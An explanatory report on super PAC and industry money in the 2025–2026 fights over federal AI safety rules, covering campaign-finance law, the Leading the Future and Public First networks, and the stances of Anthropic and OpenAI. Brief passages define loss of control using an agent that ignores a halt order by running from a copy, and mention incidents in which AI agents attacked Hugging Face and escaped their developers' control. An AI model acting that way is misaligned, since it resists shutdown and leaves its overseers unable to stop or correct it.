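# Super PAC and industry spending on federal AI safety legislation, 2025–2026

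## Background: how outside election money works and which AI rules were in dispute

The 2026 midterm elections filled every seat in the US House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. By mid-July, super PACs focused on artificial intelligence (AI) had spent $43.3 million on races for Congress, according to OpenSecrets figures in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Two rival networks accounted for about $40 million of that. Leading the Future, whose main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state AI laws. Public First, whose chief known funder is the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules and opposes federal efforts to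 freeze state laws without replacing them with adequate safeguards.

US law regulates election money most strictly when a candidate controls it and least strictly when outside groups spend it independently. This explains most of the arrangements described below, including why both networks look so complicated.

### Gifts to candidates and corporate PACs

An executive can support a candidate by giving directly to the campaign. In 2025–2026, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law. The primary and the general election count separately, so the usual maximum is $7,000. Campaigns report what they raise and spend every quarter, which makes these gifts fairly easy to trace. Massoglia (2025) reports in *Money in Politics Roundup* that in October 2024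 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $3,300, then the legal maximum, to each of two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. Both later became central to the fight over a federal ban on state AI rules. I would not make much of this, since Altman gave before that fight began and $3,300 is a very small sum in a Senate campaign.

A company generally may not give to a federal candidate from its own treasury, but it may set up a corporate PAC, a committee that collects voluntary gifts from employees and passes them on to candidates. Each employee may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year. Once the PAC qualifies as what the FEC calls a "multicandidate" committee, it may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Anthropic formed a corporate PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026, and it will give to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support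 Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told WYSU that in earlier cycles Silicon Valley's money came mostly through executives' personal gifts and corporate PACs. This cycle differs in the scale of its uncapped money.

### Super PACs and the rule against coordination

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections and a later case, *SpeechNow*, allowed committees to pool such money. They may take any amount from individuals, companies and unions. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions: foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors. The president of a company with a federal contract can therefore give personal money to a super PAC, even though the company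 cannot contribute.

In exchange for having no caps, a super PAC has to keep its distance. It makes independent expenditures, meaning adverts, mailings and the like that openly support or oppose a candidate and that no campaign has helped to plan. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a test with three parts, all of which must hold before an advert counts as coordinated:

- Someone other than the campaign pays for it.
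- The content is electoral. An advert qualifies if it urges a vote for or against a candidate, or if it names a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's own district or state within 90 days of the election.
- The payer and the campaign have interacted in a way the rules forbid. The campaign may have asked for the advert, helped to decide its content or timing, or discussed its plans with the payer. Information can also pass through a shared vendor or a former staff member who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days.

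A coordinated advert becomes a gift to the candidate and falls under the caps.

The rules against coordination have broad exemptions. A super PAC may use any public information, including the candidate's website and speeches, and a vendor may work for both the super PAC and the campaign if a written firewall policy separates the two teams. The exemption that matters most for AI policy covers questions about legislation. A super PAC may ask a candidate where she stands on overriding state AI laws and then spend a million dollars to help elect her based on her answer, as long as they don't discuss her campaign's plans or needs.

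Enforcement is also weak. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, but only two of its six seats were filled in October 2025, according to Massoglia.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the caps on contributions to candidates survived and that the Court relied on them in its reasoning. An AI industry donor may give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year for its general account, and the party may now spend that money in coordination with a candidate without those limits. If the donor earmarks the money for that candidate, it still counts against the $3,500 cap. The ruling did not loosen the rules for super PACs, which remain bound by the coordination test.

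### A dollar with a name on it

If Greg Brockman gives money to Leading the Future as an individual, the committee's FEC report lists his name and his employer, OpenAI, even though the company did not give the money. Leading the Future is the parent committee of a network that includes American Mission, for Republican races, and Think Big, for Democratic ones. As of 4 June 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed no adverts bought by the parent itself, but did show a $5 million transfer to American Mission on 15 December 2025. The structure copies that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, and it lets the same donors back candidates of both parties.

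American Mission then buys the advert. A voter can use public records to trace the advert to American Mission, then to Leading the Future, and then to Brockman. But because the committees pool their money, nobody can tell whose money bought which advert, so claims that a particular donor "paid for" a particular attack are always slightly imprecise.

Super PACs must disclose their spending sooner than their donors. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a super PAC must report adverts within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Donors are reported quarterly or monthly in an election year. Leading the Future (2026) covered 15 August to 31 December 2025 in one report, which listed receipts of $50.3 million and was due on 31 January 2026, so a gift made in August could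 go undisclosed for more than five months.

The gap between spending and the disclosure of donations matters most at the end of a campaign. Under the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*, committees had until 3 December, a month after the vote, to report money received between 15 October and 23 November. Building the Future, a late addition to the Leading the Future network, began advertising only in mid-October. On 1 December, Transformer's tracker listed $2.51 million of the group's adverts but $0 in receipts, because the latest figures for its donations ran only to 30 September.

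### A dollar without one

A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, that may do some political work alongside its main purpose of promoting social welfare. The limit on that political work is unsettled. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)*, the Internal Revenue Service has at times suggested that nearly half of a group's spending could go to elections, and in the autumn of 2025 a federal district court found the agency's standards unconstitutionally vague. The Center has filed a brief in the case arguing for a much tighter limit. A 501(c)(4) can accept gifts of any size and generally need not publish its donors.

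The exception is when the nonprofit buys election adverts itself. For years an FEC rule required it to name only donors who had given for the specific advert. Donors do not earmark money that way, so the reports regularly listed adverts but no donors, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted. A court threw the rule out in 2018, and the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020) describes the ruling that upheld that decision. The nonprofit must now name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year to influence federal elections. That made direct advertising less attractive to groups whose donors prefer privacy. A nonprofit can instead make a grant to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor.

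Public First uses this route. An unnamed person gives money to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the head of the network, which passes it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's arm for Democratic races. About three-quarters of the $20.74 million that this committee had raised by 30 September 2026 came directly from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's tracker. In a report of 24 April 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) listed payments to the vendor Bryson Gillette of $18,000 for production and $57,720 for digital advertising in connection with Brian Poindexter, a candidate in Ohio's 7th district. Together, these payments came to more than seven times what a corporate PAC could give the same candidate over a primary and a general election. A voter could trace the advert's funding back to Public First Action, but not to the unnamed donor.

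Anthropic's part in the network is public because the company announced it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that Anthropic, which gave $20 million, was the only disclosed donor to Public First Action in the spring of 2026, and that one of the nonprofit's leaders said it had more than $50 million in cash. At least $30 million had therefore come from undisclosed gifts.

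Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, whose donors are equally private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that the comparison still favours Leading the Future because Build American AI is not its main tool for influencing elections. I think that is right about elections, but it leaves out the issue campaigns that Build American AI runs. An advert that attacks AI regulation without urging a vote for or against anyone is not an independent expenditure, so totals of independent expenditures understate what either side spends on persuasion.

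### Why safe-seat primaries are cheap

In a safe seat, one party is almost sure to win, so the winner of its primary will probably take the seat. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so there are fewer voters to reach. They are also easier to sway, because the candidates all belong to the same party and party labels don't help them choose. In a crowded race with no runoff, a candidate may win with a third of the vote.

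The caps make outside money count for more. A super PAC can raise $1 million from one donor. To match that with individual gifts, a candidate needs 286 people to give the full $3,500 for the primary, and a little-known state legislator may not know 286 people who would give that much.

Outside groups can influence a safe-seat primary cheaply only when no one spends heavily against them. In New York's 12th district, a Democratic stronghold in Manhattan, both networks spent heavily on the same primary, which made it expensive. Even a clear win yields only one House vote out of 435.

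### The AI rules at stake

The federal proposals that the two networks fought over mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Bills often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Four terms recur in the proposals.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, run by its developer, an outside auditor or a government body. A tester might put a model in a sealed computer network, tell it to break into a target machine, and record how often it succeeds.

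*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. An example would be an AI agent that engineers order to halt but that keeps running from a copy it started on a machine they cannot reach. A criminal using a model to write malicious software is a different problem, because the system is doing what its user wants.

*Preemption* occurs when a federal rule overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans attached a moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. It would have blocked a range of state laws, including those against discriminatory uses of AI and the manipulation of minors.

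*Floor preemption* removes only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, while ordinary preemption could also remove stronger ones. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, floor preemption would remove a state law allowing 30 days but keep one requiring a report within three.

The networks disagreed first about who should write the rules. Leading the Future wants one national standard, arguing that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies in their race with China. Public First wants states to keep legislating until Congress enacts adequate safeguards. One such state law is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. The second question is testing. Large developers already test their own models voluntarily, and Congress has to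 decide whether to require this, who should run the tests, and whether a bad result can delay a release. These questions are separable. A national standard could be stricter than any existing state law or require almost nothing, and a legislator could reasonably accept preemption of state laws in exchange for mandatory testing.

Any of this would require Congress to pass a law. A bill must pass the House and the Senate in the same form and then be signed by the president or survive his veto. In practice, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill. Budget bills can avoid that requirement, which helps to explain why the 2025 moratorium was put in one. It failed anyway, when every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove it.

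Blocking a bill is therefore much easier than passing one, and both networks needed a bill passed. If Congress does nothing, state laws stand and developers face no federal duty to test. Leading the Future could defeat mandatory testing by helping to keep Congress idle, but it could not get preemption that way. For Public First, inaction would leave state laws safe but would not bring federal testing. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told WYSU that the main battle so far had been over "whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation at all". If Congress passes no AI law, that is weak evidence about whose money worked, because inaction gives each side half of what it wanted and is also what happens to most bills.

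## Leading the Future: donors, structure and aims

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate cut the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Two political consultants from opposite parties run it. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, once worked for former New York governor Andrew Cuomo and has been a strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate, and now heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee, according to Fortune (2025). The two planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and then move into federal races.

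Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, described Leading the Future's purpose as defeating candidates who favour stricter regulation. Vlasto and Moffatt instead emphasise helping candidates who share their views. "Candidates who grasp the stakes can expect us to help elevate that message," they wrote in a statement that NOTUS, a Washington news site, quoted when the network filed its first accounts.

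### Who gave, and when

Leading the Future's founders announced more than $100 million at the launch, but most of that was only pledged. The committee had received $25 million, which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given a few days earlier. The table below lists outside donors' gifts to the network's super PACs. It draws on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a ledger built from FEC records, and on NOTUS's account of the year-end filings.

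| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 |
| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, the company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
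| By 31 December 2025 | Perplexity, an AI software company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |

These gifts total $75.85 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave about two-thirds of the money and the Brockmans about a third, with each pair splitting its share equally. Everyone else gave just over 1%. Three households therefore gave nearly all the money, although the launch announcement presented a coalition of investors and companies.

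Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), so almost all of the money came from donors who stand to gain if OpenAI does well. That does not make the network an arm of OpenAI, since Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in many AI companies and would want light rules for all of them.

Totals for the network vary by source, mostly because of double counting. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million counts $5 million twice, once when Leading the Future received it and again when Think Big did. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* reports FEC data through 14 October 2026 that put the parent committee's receipts at $75.98 million, slightly more than its donors gave. The difference is probably bank interest.

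The parent committee's cash rose once, when Andreessen and Horowitz gave again, and then fell as it passed money to its arms.

| End of reporting period | Cash held by the parent | Main change since the last entry |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $39.3 million | $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission |
| 31 March 2026 | just over $51 million | $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz |
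| 30 June 2026 | $31.5 million | $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission |
| 14 October 2026 | $23.8 million | no new donations in the third quarter |

The figures for March and June come from Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. NOTUS reports a further $5 million transfer to the nonprofit Build American AI in 2025. That seems inconsistent with the filing, because a committee that took in $50.3 million and had $39.3 million left cannot have paid out $15 million.

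### The $125 million claim

On the day it filed those 2025 accounts, the network told reporters that it had raised $125 million in the second half of the year and held $70 million in cash. The filings listed about $51 million from outside donors across the three super PACs. Both figures can be correct if "raised" includes promises and undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit. The reconstruction that follows is arithmetic, not the network's own account.

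Andreessen and Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February 2026, and the network was expecting the same from the Brockmans. Adding both to the $51 million gives $101 million, which fits the "more than $100 million" announced at launch. The remaining $24 million or so most likely went to Build American AI. The cash figures also suggest this, since the three super PACs held roughly $50 million at the end of December and about $20 million of the $70 million must have been elsewhere. By then the nonprofit had also launched a $10 million advertising campaign.

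If this is right, the network had about $75 million in hand at the end of 2025 and pledges of another $50 million, half of which donors later paid. That would put the real total by the autumn of 2026 close to $100 million. In July, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) still gave the figure as $125 million, more than three months after the Brockmans' second gift was due. The larger figure was useful to the network whether or not the money arrived, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill would have heard it.

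### What each arm does

Leading the Future itself is a treasury. By 14 October 2026 it had paid out $52.2 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Its arms bought the adverts. Citation Needed counted $37.3 million of independent expenditures across 50 races by late November:

- Think Big, the Democratic arm, spent $18.5 million. About $8.2 million of that went on opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and the main author of the state's AI safety law, in his primary for Congress.
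- American Mission, the Republican arm, spent $16.3 million, all of it in support of candidates.
- Building the Future, which promotes candidates who favour data centres, spent $2.5 million.

The network describes itself as bipartisan and supported candidates in both parties, but it spent $18.8 million for Republicans and $10.3 million for Democrats. It also spent heavily against a Democrat and nothing against any Republican.

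Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, is its hardest arm to follow. It ran a $10 million television and social media campaign for a uniform national approach that would override tougher state rules, according to Particle.news' *AI Spending War Escalates as Tech-Backed Super PAC Launches $10 Million Drive*. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators, all Republicans, in eight states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker of the spending, notes that the nonprofit supported them with issue adverts, so the sums do not appear in any public filing.

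Some of the nonprofit's persuasion did not look like advertising. *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, published in Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of the network, collects the reporting. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote in WIRED that marketing agencies had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. She knew because an agency had tried to recruit her. A week earlier Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, had found the nonprofit paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

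Lorenz and Johnston later connected the nonprofit to two X accounts that posed as opponents. One mocked people who fear AI, while the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be such a person and posted violent imagery. This allegation is much more serious than the influencer deals, but the evidence for it is investigative reporting about anonymous accounts. The evidence for the influencer campaign is stronger because Lorenz received the offer herself.

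### What the network says it wants

Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". Reuters quotes the group as opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, speaks of "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". These phrases could fit a law that required every developer of a frontier model to pass an outside evaluation before release, or one that required nothing and only stopped the states from acting.

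Leading the Future's position on New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the clearest evidence of what the network will accept. Bores had pushed for a stronger version, but before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and cut its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the final act, and Vlasto cites this support as proof that the group does not oppose state laws as such. The group kept spending against Bores, largely because of the version he had wanted.

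The network's position on RAISE fits its stated preference for uniform rules. A company that already has to comply with California's law loses little when New York adopts something similar, whereas a stricter New York law would give it a second set of duties and might in practice set the standard for the whole country. The position also shows that the network will tolerate mandatory incident reports when the terms are mild. Its support for RAISE reveals much less about its views on mandatory testing, or on what a developer must do if it loses control of a system.

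Critics read the "national framework" as a euphemism for blocking state AI laws without replacing them. Last year's attempts in Congress to limit state laws would have put little in their place, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists preemption without an equivalent federal standard among the positions the network has backed. Statements by some of its candidates support that reading. Andy Barr, whom it backed for the Senate in Kentucky, told a local newspaper that he favours federal legislation to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state both say on their websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation.

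Other choices fit this pattern less well. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill the network's donors would not be expected to want. Hashim and Irwin take this as a sign that the network had strayed from its mission, but it may have been buying goodwill from someone who was going to win anyway. In April it also announced its support for Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who is one of the five members of House Democrats' commission on AI and so will probably have a say in any bill, whatever his views. If the network was paying for access, its list of candidates is a poor guide to what it wants in a testing law, and their later votes will be a poor measure of what its money achieved.

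### Two companies in Delaware

On 6 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. It alleges that each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total so far that year, to two corporations in Delaware. Both corporations were registered on the same day in 2025 and list mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Center argues that the super PACs are improperly concealing which firms make the adverts and send the messages.

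A super PAC must report whom it pays and for what. If it pays a newly created company, and that company hires the producers and buys the airtime, only the company appears in the public record. The tracker's log lists Lantern Production Consultants as the payee for Think Big and Summit Ridge Media Group as the payee for American Mission. These are probably the two corporations in the complaint.

This kind of arrangement can be innocent. Campaigns commonly pay an agency that then buys the advertising, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, on the other side, also reports payments to an agency. The Center's case depends on the companies being new, having no real offices and receiving nearly all the money. Outsiders who do not know the vendors cannot check whether any of them also work for the candidate, which the coordination rules restrict.

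The practice continued after the complaint. By late October the network had routed more than $30 million through the Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and the matter was still an allegation at that point. The FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, so its silence is not evidence for or against the allegation. The commission was unlikely to settle the question before the vote, since in October 2025 it had too few members to open an investigation.

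### The donors step back

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it told the New York Times that it expected the second half by the end of March. The money did not arrive by then or in the following quarter. In May Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In June he wrote to OpenAI staff on Slack that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

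The public learned of this only on 30 September, when the Times reported the message. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the payment was already late in April and that Brockman told his staff in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Many accounts wrongly date the withdrawal to September, which makes it look like a response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

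Pressure from OpenAI's own staff is a better explanation. Employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Two days after the Times story, Lovely (2026) published a set of the internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. Staff warned that the connection was damaging the company's reputation and could drive people to Anthropic, according to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك*. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so the threat to leave for a rival carried more weight than it would in most industries.

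Several others have claimed a share of the credit. Guardrails Alliance attributes the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Truthout reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives had worked to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose election spending has become divisive among Democrats. Hashim and Irwin mention that their newsletter's coverage reportedly fed the backlash. All of them benefit if people believe that pressure works. Brockman's message supports their main point, since he gave the effect on colleagues as his concern, but his disagreement over spending decisions may also have influenced him.

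Conway then broke with the operation. In October Jay Carney, who works for him, said that Conway regretted ever giving money to it. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) reported that he had also cut ties with Fairshake in August 2024, after it said it would support the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake by courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. The spending totals, which include $18.8 million for Republicans, are consistent with that. However, Conway's own $500,000 went to Think Big, so it helped fund the campaign against Bores but did not pay for any Republican's adverts.

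The retreat made very little financial difference. Conway's gift was less than 1% of the total. The Brockmans' missing $25 million would have added a third to what the network's super PACs had raised, but the super PACs did not run short without it. They reported $34 million in cash in their last filings before the election and spent about $9 million on adverts between mid-October and late November. Unless overheads were very large, they finished with about $25 million unspent, roughly what Brockman had withheld. Hashim and Irwin suspected in October that the network and its remaining donors would regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan.

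A more serious problem was finding candidates who wanted the network's help. *Bleeding the Future*, a page by the ChatGPT boycott organisers QuitGPT, asked candidates to refuse the network's money, with the support of more than 50 grassroots organisations. The page makes sweeping accusations, including that the network's main goal is to destroy AI regulation "by any means", which the network's support for the final RAISE Act contradicts. A pledge of this kind can work even when the accusations behind it are exaggerated, because candidates have to answer for help they receive, even if they did not want it. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction. By Sledge's count, only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to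 contested general election races by late October.

Most of the network's candidates won, but most of those it chose were expected to. Several of its riskier picks lost in November, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, thinks the real aim was to frighten legislators into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". If she is right, any effect came before anyone voted and would not show up in the spending totals or election results. That aim would also explain why the network publicized its money so heavily. But evidence of bills that frightened legislators never introduced is hard to find. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills, which does not suggest that legislators had been scared into silence.

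### OpenAI's position

Ten days before Brockman's message to staff, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views" and described the Brockmans' donation as personal. This is correct under election law.

Critics object that Brockman is not OpenAI's only connection to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin write that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the group. If the company's head of policy helped design the group and its president paid for a third of it, a legislator can learn little from the legal distinction about what OpenAI wants. Brockman's gifts also differ from the private politics that would normally be his own business, because they went to a committee concerned only with how the government regulates his company's product.

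The distance became harder to maintain in September 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. The White House accord that Brockman signed for the company later that month includes a voluntary commitment to work with independent auditors. Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 House and Senate races. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Brockman had written on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". His personal spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters on the donations.

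OpenAI and Leading the Future both want national rules, but they differ, at least on paper, over what the rules should require. The mandatory safeguards OpenAI calls for would need the votes of members of Congress who are willing to restrict AI developers, and its president's money had helped to elect some who say they are not. Dropping the second gift did not undo this, because the first $25 million had gone into a common pool that the network was still using to buy adverts in October. OpenAI may well have changed its mind between August 2025 and September 2026, as its own systems gave it reason to. Even so, the company's lobbying and its president's donation were by then working against each other on how strict a federal law should be.

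### Meta and the money outside the network

Meta, which develops its own AI models, put company money into state politics instead. Its committees had spent $1.9 million by 22 June 2026, according to the tracker. In February, Meta gave $1.37 million to one of them, Forge the Future, which works in Texas state races. Another, Making Our Tomorrow, spent about $286,000 on mailers, digital adverts and voter contact in four Illinois races in the first half of March.

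Meta also had two much larger committees that had not yet spent anything, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and a California super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META), with $20 million. The company said the California committee would support candidates who favour AI, Particle.news reported. Together the two held almost as much as Leading the Future's super PACs had raised from all their donors. Because these committees work in state races, they report much of their spending to state regulators, and it does not appear in federal totals.

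State legislators write the laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override. A company that can help elect them has some protection if preemption fails, and this protection does not depend on winning 60 votes in the Senate. Meta's spending on state elections therefore complements the network's efforts, although the two have separate donors and committees.

The largest sums went to President Donald Trump's super PAC and other projects associated with him. The AI executives who met Trump at the end of September had collectively given these more than $220 million, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited by Truthout. This is nearly three times what outside donors gave to Leading the Future's super PACs. Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, said the executives had "effectively bought themselves a seat at the AI regulatory table". The same executives also have interests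 in tariffs, government contracts and antitrust cases, so it is unclear how much of the $220 million counts as spending on AI rules.

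## Public First, Anthropic and the groups that want stricter rules

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First's policy aims are fairly specific, while Leading the Future's are vague. However, the public does not know who supplied most of Public First's money, whereas Leading the Future's main donors are on file with the FEC.

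### How the nonprofit feeds the super PACs

Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), passes money to three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, has no party label. Citation Needed's *Public First*, its ledger for this network, lists $4.9 million in receipts and no adverts for Public First PAC, so that PAC probably collects donations for the other two.

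The nonprofit's first transfer was $50,000 to Defending Our Values on 24 December 2025. Between 17 and 24 February 2026 it sent the super PACs $5.5 million in six payments, and it added $3 million on 16 April. The ledger must be missing later transfers, because it shows Jobs and Democracy PAC receiving only $2.9 million but spending $16 million.

The same ledger lists $23.3 million of independent expenditures in 14 races. Two-thirds of that supported Democrats, mostly Alex Bores in New York, and 28% supported Republicans. The network spent $838,300 against Republicans and nothing against Democrats, the reverse of Leading the Future's pattern.

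The group's own figure for the whole election is much larger, more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Late adverts explain part of the gap. The group may also count spending that the FEC does not treat as independent expenditure, such as policy adverts.

Public First also concentrated its money on far fewer races than it had planned. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported in February that it intended to back 30 to 50 candidates for state and federal office. In July Carson told CNBC that it would enter 50 to 60 races. It ended up backing 17 candidates for Congress, well short of either figure even allowing for some state races.

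### What is known about the $80 million

In June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that only $20 million of the total had come from Anthropic. According to the ledger, other donors had given about $4.3 million directly to the super PACs. That leaves between $55 million and $60 million from donors the public cannot identify, depending on whether the $80 million includes those direct gifts.

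Outsiders cannot check the total. Carson told the New York Times in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When a reporter asked in April whether that figure referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesman did not answer, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X were among the donors. The organisers attributed the June surge to a backlash against industry spending on attacks. That is plausible, since Bores lost his primary on 23 June after Leading the Future's campaign against him, but a group raising money also has an incentive to give that explanation.

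Anthropic's share of the nonprofit's funding is often overstated. In September, Scripps News reported that half of the $80 million had come from the company, but this compared the nonprofit's June total with Anthropic's donations through July, when it gave another $20 million. Including that gift, the nonprofit's claimed total was at least $100 million, and Anthropic's share was at most 40%.

### What Anthropic asked for in February and in July

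On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million and named four priorities that it shared with Public First Action:

- transparency rules that let the public see how frontier developers manage risks
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of the nearest high risks, which it named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

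The announcement also warned that powerful systems might act against their users' intentions and beyond their control, but none of the four priorities deals with that risk. A candidate could also have accepted all four without supporting any requirement to let outsiders test a model.

Anthropic (2026) went much further in its second announcement, on 21 July, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and citing its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as part of the reason. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited set of cyber defenders.

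Anthropic summarised its alternative, drawn from its Advanced AI Framework. Developers of models that pose a catastrophic risk would have to test them, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and run a robust security programme. Governments would be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. In February Anthropic had asked mainly for companies to publish information, but in July it asked for governments to have the power to stop deployment. Anthropic calls the framework the strongest proposal from any frontier developer or policymaker.

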